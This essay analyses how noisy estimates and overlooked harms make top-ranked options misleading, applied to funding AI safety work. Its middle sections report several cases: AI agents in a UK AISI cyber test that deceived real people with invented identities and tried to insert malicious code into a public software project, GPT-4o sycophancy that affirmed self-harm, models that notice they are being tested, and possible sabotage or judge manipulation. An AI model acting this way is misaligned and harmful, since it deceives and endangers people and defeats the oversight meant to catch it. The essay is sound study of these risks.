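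If a funder uses the same estimates to make the long list, the short list and the final choice, the same chance errors influence the selection at every stage. New estimates for the short list help, provided the analysts don't repeat the original mistakes.

Selecting for extreme results is safe when luck can't produce them. Denrell and colleagues contrast trading with sprinting. An unskilled trader can have a spectacular year by luck, but someone who usually runs 100 metres in 15 seconds will never run it in under 10.

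### The heavy-tail theorem

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for the average value of the selected options. It studies language models trained to score well on an imperfect measure of what people want. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The proof first appeared in two 2023 posts, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* and its technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*.

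Write V for an option's true value, X for the error and U = V + X for the estimate. Now look only at options whose estimate is at least t, and let t rise. The theorem has three conditions:

1. V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
2. X is subexponential. This means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, the cause is almost always one huge error rather than two medium ones.
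3. Very large true values are much rarer than equally large errors. Formally, for some power p above 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) ÷ P(X > t) goes to zero.

Then E[V | U ≥ t], the average true value of the selected options, approaches E[V], the average of the whole pool, so extreme selection ends up no better than picking at random.

The estimate for an option with true value v reaches the threshold t if its error is at least t − v. The proof sorts options into four groups using a cut-off h, which grows slowly with t.

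- Options worth less than −h are rare, and they need an even larger error than t. They have almost no effect on the average.
- Options worth between −h and h need an error of somewhere between t − h and t + h. The tail of the error is so flat there that they all have nearly the same chance, so selection barely changes the mix.
- Options worth between h and t − h get in through a fairly large value combined with a fairly large error. By the second condition, this is much rarer than one huge error.
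- Options worth more than t − h get in mostly on merit. By the third condition, they are also much rarer than huge errors.

At high thresholds, nearly all the selected options therefore come from the second group. As h grows, that group comes to include almost the whole pool, so its average approaches the pool's average.

Because the pool's average can be negative, the options with the highest estimates can do harm on average. Suppose half the options do 1 unit of good and half do 2 units of damage, so the average option is worth −0.5. With errors from the t-distribution, the top half of the estimates has an average true value of 0.44, and so does the top quarter. The top tenth averages only 0.08, and the top hundredth averages −0.43. A funder who picks only from the top hundredth therefore does nearly as much damage on average as one who picks at random. With bell-curve errors of spread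 1, nearly every option in the top tenth would be a good one.

If the average option is slightly good, as Karnofsky suspects of AI safety work, the same selection leads back to a slightly good option. Heavy-tailed error can waste the effort of selecting, but if the error is independent of true value, it can't make the chosen option worse on average than the pool. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a short proof. For any given error, requiring a high estimate means requiring a high true value, which can't lower the average.

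### When selection keeps working

Kwa and colleagues also prove an opposite result for errors with very light tails. The error X is still independent of true value, but P(X > t + 1) ÷ P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for bell-curve errors. If true values have a finite mean and no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options then grows without limit as the threshold rises.

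The proof compares options worth less than some amount c with options worth more than c + 1. To pass the same threshold, the worse options need an error at least one unit larger. When the threshold is high, this makes them much less likely to pass, so the better options far outnumber them among those that pass. This holds for any c, so the average value of the options that pass rises without limit as the threshold rises.

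Heavy-tailed errors are also harmless if true values have much heavier tails. The theorem then applies with value and error swapped, so an enormous estimate almost always indicates an enormous true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that if both have the same heavy tail, an extreme estimate is equally likely to be almost all value or almost all error.

### Errors that depend on value

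Selection can be unsafe even when errors follow a bell curve, if their size depends on the true value. Suppose that true values have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. The analyst measures options worth between −1 and 1 with unbiased errors that have a spread of 2, and measures all the others exactly. If every option had an independent error with a spread of 2, expected value would rise by a fifth of a unit for each extra unit of estimate, without limit. Measuring the best options more accurately makes the extreme top of the ranking worse, because a very high estimate then almost always belongs to an ordinary option with a large error, and the average value of the selected options never exceeds 1.

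Sign errors become common if the harmful options are the ones that are hard to measure. If the true values stay the same, but harmful options have an error spread of 3 and beneficial ones have a spread of 1, an option with an estimate of 1 has a 25% chance of being harmful. The chance rises to 31% at an estimate of 2, 51% at 3, and 79% at 4. Half the options in the pool are harmful, so a funder who picks one with an estimate of 4 is more likely to choose a harmful option than one who picks at random. This happens even though the errors are unbiased, because only the positive errors reach the top of the list.

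*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* uses the same idea to show that selection can also make the average value worse than choosing at random, even with an unbiased evaluator. This can happen with any distribution of true values that has a finite mean and no lower limit, if the errors grow fast enough as options get worse.

### Do estimates of AI strategies fit?

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* applies the theorem to AI systems that write AI safety research plans. If people generate huge numbers of plans and keep those that human judges rate highest, the quality of the selected plans depends on how heavy the tail of the judges' errors is. The post recommends relying on such ratings only if there is some reason to think that the errors are light-tailed, that dependence between the errors and the plans' true quality helps, or that training an AI on feedback differs from selecting high scores.

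The post itself gives reasons to doubt that error and value are independent. More complicated plans probably have larger effects and are harder to evaluate, while some very good plans may be easier to evaluate, such as those that come with a formal proof. One reviewer raised the stronger objection that a plan might score well because it manipulates the judge, which would not look like random noise.

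Kwa and colleagues tested the tails of two fairly small reward models, which are programs that predict how people would rate a piece of text. When one of them scored 16,000 texts written by a language model, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random text were harder to classify. A direct search for high-scoring text found only modest scores. This suggests light-tailed error, but only indirectly, because nobody measured the errors themselves. It is also weak evidence about the errors people make when they estimate the effects of a treaty or a research programme.

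Those people often multiply uncertain factors, such as the chance of a catastrophe, the share of that chance a strategy would remove and the number of people at risk. If each factor could be several times too high or too low, the errors in the product are heavy-tailed. But these errors also grow in proportion to the true value, so the theorem doesn't apply. If true values and error factors both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, shrinkage works on that scale, and a higher estimate always indicates a higher value. Multiplying positive numbers always gives a positive result, so the sign of the estimate depends on which harms the analyst subtracts.

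More worryingly, ambitious strategies may have larger effects in both directions, along with larger errors in their estimates. If both grow in proportion to a strategy's size, and errors vary as much as true values, the posterior mean is half the estimate whatever the size, so the top-ranked strategy still has the highest expected value. But a very high estimate mostly indicates a very large strategy. If strategies of every order of magnitude are also equally common and the funder can't observe their size, the chance of harm stays at 25% however high the estimate, while the possible damage grows with the estimate.

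AI strategies seem closest to these dependent cases, because those with the largest claimed effects usually rely on the longest and least tested chains of reasoning. If so, the theorem for independent errors is a poor guide in either direction.

Funders could collect some evidence on this by having several teams estimate the same strategies without seeing each other's work. If most of their estimates were close but a few differed enormously, that would suggest heavy-tailed errors. If disagreement grew with the size of the estimate, the top of the list would be the least reliable part. A funder could also commission new estimates for the top few strategies and for the group just below them. If the top few came out lower the second time, they would resemble the acts in the top 20. Raw scores alone can't settle the question, because a few enormous scores could come from enormous errors or from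 strategies that really are that good.

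## How unexamined harms pass through a ranking

Unlike noise, an unexamined harm can only make an estimate too high. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how such harms affect a ranking. The model leaves out undiscovered benefits.

Each option has at most one harmful pathway, which does enough damage to make the option worse than doing nothing. The model assumes that:

1. The pathway exists with probability p.
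2. The evaluator examines it with probability q, whether or not it exists.
3. An examination always detects a real harm and never reports a false one.
4. If the evaluator doesn't examine the pathway, the estimate counts it as zero.

An option with a detected harm drops down the list, so the funder picks from the options where the evaluator found nothing.

Suppose there are 100 options, with p = 0.3 and q = 0.6. Thirty options are harmful, and the evaluator catches 18 of them and misses 12. Of the 70 harmless options, the evaluator examines 42 and not the other 28. Removing the 18 leaves 82 options, of which 40 are unexamined, including the 12 harmful ones. The unexamined share has risen from 40% to 49%, while the chance that an option is harmful has fallen from 30% to 15%.

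In general, an option drops out only if it is harmful and the evaluator examined it, which has probability pq. A share of 1 − pq therefore remains. Unexamined options never drop out, so among the options that remain:

unexamined share = (1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq)

remaining chance of harm = p(1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq)

Search teams use the second formula to update the chance that a wreck lies in a square of seabed where they have looked and found nothing.

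As long as p and q are both between 0 and 1, ranking raises the unexamined share and lowers the chance of harm, because it removes only options that are both examined and harmful. The winner can therefore be less examined than a typical option and still be safer.

How strongly ranking favours unexamined options depends on how common the harms are. The table keeps q at 0.6, so the evaluator always leaves 40% of the full list unexamined.

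| Chance of harm in the full list | Unexamined share, no harm found | Chance of harm, no harm found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 4% |
| 30% | 49% | 15% |
| 50% | 57% | 29% |
| 80% | 77% | 62% |

By reading "none found" as "none exists", the funder mistakenly treats the 15% as zero. The 15% is also an average over winners the evaluator examined, whose chance of harm is zero, and winners it didn't examine, whose chance is still 30%. The funder learns more from finding out whether the evaluator examined the winner than from the winner's rank.

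It can be hard to tell from public records whether anyone looked for harms. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, has authors state on a checklist whether their paper discusses possible negative effects on society. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) answers "N/A", with the explanation "We do not foresee any direct negative impact of our work." But under the conference's guidelines, "N/A" means that the work has no societal impact. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which presents a way to train reasoning models to be safer, answers "Yes" and discusses harms including misuse, needless refusals and a false sense of security. Someone who compared the two papers by counting their listed harms would mark down *ThinkSafe*, even though its answer reflects a closer look for harms. Two papers can't show how common this is, and *Market Incentives* may really have no harms.

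### New options and old checks

Evaluators are unlikely to examine every option equally. People have had years to find fault with an established programme, but perhaps only weeks with a new proposal. Suppose p is 0.3 for both kinds, but evaluators have examined 80% of the established options and only 20% of the new ones. An established option with no detected harm then has an 8% chance of being harmful, and a new one has a 26% chance.

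Both figures are below 30%, so unequal scrutiny alone can't make the winner more dangerous than the average option, though it can make the winner more dangerous than options ranked below it. If a harmful pathway would lower an option's score by 200 points, a new option scoring 100 is worth about 49 on average, the same as an old option scoring only about 65. New options also tend to have noisier estimates, which put them at the top of the list more often, so the 26% figure may apply to a funder's top choice more often than the 8% one.

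Even a familiar kind of project can carry new risks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how AI models could be misused. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in July 2026 in which AI agents tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In ten of 122 runs across seven models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

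AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, perhaps correctly, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models did nothing similar in 44 runs.

In terms of the model, somebody had examined this pathway, but the examination was out of date. A funder looking at AISI's long record of cyber tests would have counted this option among the old ones, although new AI models had made it more like the new ones.

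The incident doesn't show that the project did more harm than good. The attacks failed, and AISI learned that a model could deceive real people without being told to, which is the kind of thing its tests are meant to find. But AISI also concedes that in several cases the attacks nearly succeeded and stopping them depended on human vigilance.

### When the same feature makes an option powerful and dangerous

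The model so far gives every option the same chance of a harmful pathway. But sometimes whatever makes an option powerful also makes it dangerous, which we can call shared leverage. Suppose half the options have large benefits and a 60% chance of being harmful, while the other half have small benefits and a 20% chance, so the average chance of harm is 40%. The evaluator examines 40% of the pathways in each half.

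Out of 100 high-benefit options, 60 are harmful, and the evaluator detects the harm in 24 of them. The remaining 76 are the apparent winners, with large benefits and no detected harm, but 36 of them (47%) are harmful. They are more likely to be harmful than an option picked at random from all the options. Only 13% of low-benefit options with no detected harm are harmful.

The examinations still help, since without them 60% of the high-benefit options would be harmful. But choosing by benefit steers the funder toward the dangerous half of the list. Enough scrutiny can outweigh this effect, and with these numbers the apparent winners become safer than the average option once the evaluator examines more than about 56% of the pathways.

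AISI's test is a clear case of shared leverage. AISI allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out what the models could do. Without internet access, the agents could not have reached the maintainer, but the test would have been less realistic. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, describes the same problem. These systems are productive because they can use tools, run code and browse the web, but those abilities also invalidate safety guarantees established for a chatbot.

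Automating AI research may be another case. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), automation could speed up both safety research and research that makes AI more capable. But safety research may be harder to speed up, because safety is harder to measure. A project that automates research to improve safety could then advance capabilities most when it works best.

Kokotajlo and Oprea make a more general argument in *Counterproductive Altruism*. Many people who try to do the most good with their money believe that the best interventions do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. They reply that the usual arguments for this belief, such as examples of extreme successes and the lack of an efficient market in doing good, also suggest that the worst interventions do orders of magnitude more harm. They also argue that someone who takes on an important goal may crowd out a more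 competent person, and that the loss is then as large as the success would have been.

These arguments are mostly about the size of the harm, whereas the 47% figure depends on its probability. There are three possibilities:

- If harms are about the same size everywhere, large benefits outweigh them more often, and high-benefit options are safer.
- If harms grow in proportion to benefits, high-benefit options are harmful as often as the others. The original model then still applies, and the winner is safer than average, though it does more damage when it is harmful.
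- If high-benefit options are also more likely to backfire, the winner can be more dangerous than average.

Crowding out mainly supports the middle case. It might also support the last case if the most important goals attract the most competent alternatives, but Kokotajlo and Oprea don't show that ambitious projects backfire more often. Internet access in a cyber test fits the last case because it creates a pathway that wouldn't otherwise exist.

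When larger benefits come with larger and more probable harms, the best-looking option can be a poor choice even if its expected value is positive. Suppose that in the example above, a high-benefit option does 100 points of either good or harm, and a low-benefit option does 20. If no harm has been detected in either, the high-benefit option is worth about 5 points on average and the low-benefit one about 15.

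### One pathway or many

Real projects have more than one way to go wrong. In *Improving the safety of AI evals*, Elliot McKernon, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, lists six ways in which testing AI models might do harm:

- A model might learn to deceive by trying to pass the tests.
- The tests might weed out honest models with bad goals and let deceptive ones through.
- Developers might use the results as targets for making models more capable.
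- A pass might make people overconfident.
- Evaluators might use up their tests too early, since a model can learn from them.
- A model set up to behave dangerously, as a test of the defences, might really escape.

McKernon warns that the list is probably incomplete. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* adds two pathways that come from publishing the tests. The tests could contain dangerous information, and their solutions could end up in the training data of later models.

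What happened at AISI is arguably a ninth item for McKernon's list. Escape is the closest item already on it, but AISI's agents stayed inside their test environment and used the internet access that AISI had given them.

Dividing the same total risk among several pathways doesn't change the model's result much. Suppose each option has six independent pathways, each with a 5.8% chance of existing, so the chance of at least one is still 30%. If the evaluator examines each pathway with probability 0.6 and finds nothing, the remaining chance of harm is 14%, compared with 15% when a single pathway carries all the risk.

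The number of pathways matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know whether a particular option is safe. One clean examination shows that an option is safe if there is only one pathway, but if there are six, it lowers the chance of harm only from 30% to 26%. The evaluator will have examined all six pathways for only about 5% of the options, so almost every option on the list is partly unexamined, including those people think of as checked.

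Some pathways may also be missing from the list. If the evaluator thinks of only four of the six and finds no harm in those, an 11% chance of harm remains, and further work on the same four won't lower it. Hospitals have formal methods for listing hazards before anything goes wrong, but Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, note that earlier work found some of these methods had low reliability. If so, the pathways on a list may depend partly on who drew it up.

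### Examinations that miss real harms

The model also assumes that an examination never misses a real harm. If it detects a harm only with probability d, we replace q with q × d in the formula for the remaining chance of harm. With p = 0.3, q = 0.6 and d = 0.5, that chance is 23% instead of 15%. An option that the evaluator examined and found no harm in has an 18% chance of being harmful, compared with zero in the original model.

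Some evidence about d comes from tests of AI models, since releasing a model is also an option that may have overlooked harms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats the worst behaviour found in a test as a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. Its example is from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect that GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic. The model then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. The agenda concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The previous edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), contains the same sentence.

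Whether evaluators detect a harm depends partly on what they are allowed to see. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that AI companies often give outside evaluators limited access to a model, limited information and little time. They propose three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can use the model but not look inside it, and at the highest they can study its internals and get comprehensive information. More access can reduce the number of missed harms, though it also makes security harder. Two models could therefore both pass outside evaluations even if one evaluation was much more likely to detect harms.

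The problem is worse when d is lowest for the most dangerous options. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four AI models for signs that they would sabotage research and found no confirmed instances. But AISI cautions that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success, which the method might not catch. In that case, a clean result would be weakest as evidence about the models that could do the most damage.

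An examination with d = 0 doesn't change the chance of harm. The 2026 agenda describes a case close to this. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Claude 4.6 and openly reported that its evaluations couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. If Apollo had recorded only that it found no serious problem, readers could have wrongly thought the model had been effectively examined.

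Evaluators can also flag harms that don't exist, as when worries about a Long-Term Future Fund applicant never came true. These false alarms remove harmless options from the list, which raises the chance that a remaining option is harmful. If evaluators flag harmless options at the same rate as harmful ones, that chance stays at p, however many options they examine.

### Stopping the search early

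The people who know most about a project are often its advocates, and they may stop looking for problems once the idea looks good. If they do, promising options get less scrutiny than others. If advocates examine 20% of the promising options and 80% of the rest, with p = 0.3 for both, a promising option with no detected harm has a 26% chance of being harmful, compared with 8% for the others. This is the same result as for new and old options.

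Stopping early can't by itself raise the chance that an apparent winner is harmful above 30%, because at worst it leaves the pathway unexamined. Combined with shared leverage, it can raise the chance further. If high-benefit options have a 60% chance of being harmful and advocates examine only 20% of them, the apparent winners are harmful 55% of the time, up from 47% when the evaluator examined 40%.

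Experiments suggest that people search this way, though the effects are modest. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, 2019), 84 people watched televisions and telephones pass on a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. Each person had "invested" in one type of factory and gained points for being in it, whatever they answered. Correct answers also earned points, so people had no reason to favour either answer. They still looked at fewer items before concluding that they were in the factory they wanted. They mistook the unwanted factory for the wanted one 31% of the time and made the opposite mistake 25% of the time. A second experiment with 92 people gave the same pattern.

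In *Fishing for Good News*, Heese and Chen had 496 people choose between two options, one of which would cost another participant €4. The participants didn't know which one, but they could draw as many free clues as they liked, and a computer showed them the updated odds after each clue. For about half of them, one option also paid a bonus of €1.25. When the clues so far mostly suggested that the bonus option was harmless, people who stood to get the bonus were about 15% more likely to stop at any given point than people with nothing to gain. They were 25% less likely to stop when the clues mostly suggested that it was harmful.

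This second effect limited the damage the bonus did. People with a bonus at stake harmed the other participant 32% of the time, compared with 27% for the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. Heese and Chen estimate that the 32% would have been 38% if people with a bonus had collected information like everyone else. Instead, people with a bonus kept searching after bad news in the hope of good news, and they often ended up confirming the bad news and acting on it.

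Advocates of a project may not get the same benefit. In the experiment, the clues came from a fair process and the computer calculated what they implied, but an advocate who keeps working after a worrying result can choose what to look at next and how to interpret it. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* describes an experiment in which people who had chosen an option then looked at more evidence from it, especially if they were confident in their choice. As a result, they tended to stick with their choice even when it was wrong.

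*Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* describes a version of the factory experiment in which people who felt threatened needed less evidence than others to conclude that they were in the factory they didn't want. An evaluator who is frightened of AI might therefore be quick to accept that a project is harmful, and reject some good projects.

None of these experiments involved evaluating a real project, so we can't use them to estimate how much lower q is for options with enthusiastic advocates. But the bias toward the chosen option disappeared when the experimenters decided what evidence people saw, which is a reason to let someone other than the advocate decide which pathways to examine.

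## Do overlooked benefits cancel overlooked harms?

Evaluators overlook benefits as well as harms, as in the comparison of student programmes for AI safety research. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that unforeseen benefits often rescue development projects from unforeseen trouble. A funder who sees no reason to expect more missed harms than missed benefits may therefore assume the two cancel out and accept the estimates unadjusted.

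Overlooked benefits and harms can cancel across a whole list of interventions without cancelling among those at the top, which are the only ones the funder pays for. Whether they cancel at the top depends on whether the effects an evaluator has found are evidence about the ones the evaluator missed. Two models with invented numbers give different answers.

### A short list of possible effects

We can extend the earlier model of unexamined harms by giving each option one possible benefit as well as one possible harm, both of size 1 and independent of each other. Each is still real with probability 0.3 and examined with probability 0.6, and the other assumptions stay the same. On average, 1,000 options divide as follows.

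| What the evaluator found | Number of options | Estimate | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benefit only | 148 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Both | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 672 | 0 | 0 |
| A harm only | 148 | −1 | −0.85 |

In the top group, the evaluator has already found the benefit, so they can only have missed a harm. The chance that they did is still about 15%, as it was when the model contained no benefits, and this lowers the average from 1 to 0.85. At the bottom of the list, they can only have missed a benefit, and those options are underrated by as much as the top ones are overrated, so missed benefits and missed harms cancel over the whole list.

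The same discount applies if every option has several possible benefits and an equal number of possible harms. Write b for the number of benefits found, h for the number of harms found and r for the 15% chance that an effect the evaluator hasn't found is real. An option with more benefits found than harms has b − h fewer benefits than harms left to discover, so:

average true value = (b − h) − r × (b − h) = 0.85 × estimate

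This is shrinkage again, although the evaluator made no random measurement errors. The order of the options is still correct on average. If there is one benefit and one harm of equal size, the winner can't be worse than doing nothing, because an overlooked harm only lowers its value to zero. If the harm were of size 2, about 15% of the top group would be worth −1, but the group would still average 0.71.

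### An open-ended supply of effects

Many projects have no fixed list of possible effects. Suppose instead that an option has an average of two benefits and two harms, each of size 1, and that the number of each follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. The evaluator notices each effect independently, with a fixed probability.

Under these assumptions, the number of effects the evaluator misses is independent of the number found. Similarly, someone who already knows how hard it is raining learns nothing about the drops on the right half of a paving stone by counting those on the left. An option's rank therefore doesn't help predict what the evaluator missed. If the evaluator notices 80% of benefits and 80% of harms, every option has an average of 0.4 overlooked benefits and 0.4 overlooked harms, which cancel on average for the top-ranked option as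 well as across the whole list.

Now suppose the evaluator notices 80% of benefits but only 50% of harms. On average, each option has 0.4 missed benefits and 1.0 missed harms, so it is worth 0.6 less than its estimate. This correction is the same at every rank, so the ranking doesn't change, but some positive estimates become negative. If every option also has a known cost of half a unit, one with an estimate of 0.5 after costs is worth −0.1 on average.

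If we leave out that cost, an option with an estimate of 1 has a 20% chance of being harmful, compared with 4% if the evaluator noticed 80% of both kinds of effect. The best of ten options is less likely to be harmful because its estimate is typically higher, at 3. It is worth 2.4 on average and has about a 1% chance of being harmful, compared with 40% for an option picked at random.

### Which model fits a project?

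The short list suits an option with one main reason to fund it and one main way it could fail, such as a drug that should lower blood pressure but might damage the liver. Once a trial has found the benefit, few others remain to be discovered. The open-ended model is better for something like a new research institute, which could have many small effects on different people.

They differ partly in degree. If each item on the list had a 3% chance of being real instead of 30%, the discount would fall from 15% to about 1%, because finding one benefit removes little from a long list of unlikely ones. An AI safety project often mixes the two. The evaluator has almost certainly examined its main benefit, since that is why someone proposed it, but its side effects are open-ended.

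Both models leave out the possibility that some options are good or bad in most respects. In a 2015 essay, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, gave the example of starting fights with strangers. Almost every consideration people can think of is against it, so Tomasik expected that most considerations nobody has thought of would be too. By the same reasoning, a project with many known benefits probably has others that nobody has noticed yet.

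A small change to the open-ended model produces this result. Suppose half the options average three benefits and one harm, the other half average one benefit and three harms, and the evaluator notices half of all effects. The evaluator doesn't know which group an option belongs to, so the effects they notice are evidence about the ones they miss. An option with an estimate of 2 is nine times as likely to come from the first group as from the second, and its missed effects add 0.8 on average. Its average true value is 2.8, so the options at the top of the list are underrated in this model.

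Buhler objects in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* that the considerations people happen to think of may not be representative. People may find arguments against fighting more easily because they dislike it, or arguments for it more easily because of tribal instincts. This is a good objection to relying on a list of benefits drawn up by a project's advocates, who would have found many benefits in a bad project too. It has less force when someone has looked equally hard for benefits and harms, which is the assumption behind the figure of 2.8.

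### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers have debated cancellation mostly for effects that stretch over the whole future. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) considers someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of them by a few seconds, which delays the people they meet, and so on until somebody conceives a different child than they otherwise would have. Everything that child and their descendants do is then partly a consequence of helping the old lady. These effects are likely to matter far more than her getting across the road.

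Greaves points out that random good and bad effects usually don't cancel. If each effect has size 1 and is equally likely to be good or bad, the total is on average about 8 away from zero after 100 effects and about 80 away after 10,000. This average distance grows with the square root of the number of effects, so over centuries the total will almost certainly outweigh the original good deed.

The effects do cancel in expectation, which is what matters for a decision. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping her might too, and neither is more plausible. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

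The argument relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Critics such as James Lenman reject the principle because its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose you know only that a book's cover is a single colour. The chance that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if every colour counts separately. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle fails, but argues that some restricted version must be sound, because people rely on one whenever they draw conclusions from a medical trial without strong prior beliefs about the treatment.

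Simple cluelessness gives a funder no more reason to suspect the best-looking option than any other. It adds a large random quantity to the true value of every option, which pushes each one's chance of turning out harmful toward 50% but doesn't change their expected values or ranking. This may be part of why Karnofsky's odds for the long-run future were so close to even.

Greaves is more worried about complex cluelessness, where there are reasons to think an act's unforeseen effects tend to be good, other reasons to think they tend to be bad, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. The main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets and, at the time, regularly came first in charity rankings. The standard calculation included only the deaths it prevented among children under five. But saving children also affects population size, since they may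 later have children of their own, and parents may have fewer children when more survive. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's concern that when outsiders pay for health services, governments feel less pressure to provide them.

Unlike the opposing stories about the dictator, the arguments that the world is overpopulated don't mirror the arguments that it is underpopulated. Greaves sees no plausible principle that would require assigning each side a 50% probability just because the debate is unsettled.

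None of this makes the top charity worse than the others, because any programme that saves children has population effects. But those effects grow with the number of lives saved, so they can change some charities' values more than others. Suppose that for each life saved, the knock-on effects are worth k times the direct benefit. A charity's total value is then (1 + k) times its direct benefit. If k is above −1, the ranking is correct. If k is −1.5, charities with direct benefits of 10 and 4 are worth −5 and −2, and the ranking is reversed. A mistake about k in either direction therefore distorts the estimated value of the top charity the most.

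### Considerations nobody has thought of

In the population example, people at least know what they disagree about. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) is about unawareness, which includes possibilities nobody has thought of and others people can describe only vaguely. DiGiovanni groups everything nobody has thought of into a "catch-all" and asks what we can infer about it from the possibilities we do know.

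DiGiovanni argues that we can infer very little about unknown effects from known ones, because people don't discover possibilities at random. People with a bias toward action tend to think of ways a project could help, while risk-averse people tend to think of ways it could go wrong. Personal interests, chance conversations and the views of a community's founders also influence what occurs to people. A project could look good because it is good or because its supporters found the good possibilities first. DiGiovanni doesn't claim that the overall bias is optimistic, so the argument doesn't directly support the idea that rankings favour interventions with hidden harms. It also undermines Tomasik's inference from known effects to unknown ones.

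DiGiovanni's worked example is AI control, research on keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they have goals their developers didn't intend. In one version, the research lowers the chance that rogue AIs take permanent control of the future by 2 percentage points. One of those points goes to a future under benevolent humans, and nearly all of the other goes to the catch-all. If the rogue-AI future is worth 0.7, the research is worth +0.0058 when the benevolent future is worth 2.0, but −0.0122 when it is worth only 0.2.

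DiGiovanni admits that these figures are made up, since the argument is that nobody can justify more precise ones. The reversal doesn't depend on a future under benevolent humans being worse than one under rogue AIs, which many readers will find hard to accept. This version values the catch-all at zero, so moving probability there from the rogue-AI future is a loss. The research therefore does harm whenever the benevolent future is worth less than 1.42, about twice the value of the rogue-AI one. Another version keeps the values of the futures fixed and changes only the effects of the research. If control research makes AI companies complacent, it might raise the chance of an AI takeover by half a point instead of lowering it by the same amount. Together with a larger drop in the chance of the catch-all, this changes the total from +0.0005 to −0.0045.

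### Why not assume that the unknowns cancel?

In *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, DiGiovanni (2026) quotes two defenders of cancellation, MacAskill and Soares. MacAskill argues that an action's strange indirect effects have some chance of doing harm and a matching chance of doing even more good than expected, so people can go back to considering the effects they can estimate.

DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is no reason to treat them as exactly balanced. For example, when people discover a new harm, they should also change their view of what else they may have missed, and the unknown effects then no longer balance out.

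As it stands, the reply shows only that overlooked harms and benefits may stop cancelling out once we learn more. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias can reasonably give heads a 50% chance, even if they would raise that figure after seeing it land heads. But people have already discovered many unexpected harms and benefits of AI safety work, so a funder in that field can't start from complete ignorance and has to decide what those discoveries suggest.

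Robi Rahman, commenting on the summary, argued similarly but more optimistically that if we know which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions, so the overall correction is unclear rather than zero.

Suppose that, in the open-ended model, the funder doesn't know whether evaluators notice 80% of benefits and 50% of harms or the reverse. The correction to each estimate is then either −0.6 or +0.6. If the funder gave the two cases equal weight, the corrections would cancel, but DiGiovanni considers such weights arbitrary. DiGiovanni counts one option as better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every reasonable set of probabilities.

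A winner with an estimate of 3 passes this test against doing nothing, because it is worth either 2.4 or 3.6. An option with an estimate of 0 is worth either −0.6 or 0.6, so the rule can't compare it with doing nothing. When the possible corrections are this small, unawareness matters least for the options with the highest estimates. The winner could fail the test only if the possible corrections were as large as its estimate.

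DiGiovanni thinks they are for anyone trying to do the most good for all beings across all of time. Richard Ngo objected that people also face unawareness in ordinary decisions, where nobody calls them clueless. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. A comparison fails when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details, and people understand ordinary problems well enough to avoid this. A funder with a narrow goal, such as preventing malaria deaths over the next ten years, is much closer to the ordinary case than one trying to improve the whole future.

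Even a funder with the wider goal might be able to rank the options. If the unknown correction is the same for all of them, the option with the highest estimate is the best under every set of probabilities, whether or not it beats doing nothing. DiGiovanni's conclusion that no two actions can be compared also requires the actions to have large unknown effects that differ between them. That seems plausible for a treaty and a training programme, but less so for two similar training programmes.

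DiGiovanni's rule also implies, oddly for a funder who wants to play safe, that showing the winner might be harmful is not enough to justify replacing it. Suppose the winner could be worth anything from −5 to 10, and a lower-ranked option is certain to be worth between 1 and 2. Only the lower-ranked option is definitely better than doing nothing. But if neither option beats the other under every set of probabilities, the rule gives no reason to choose the safer one.

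### Replies to the unawareness argument

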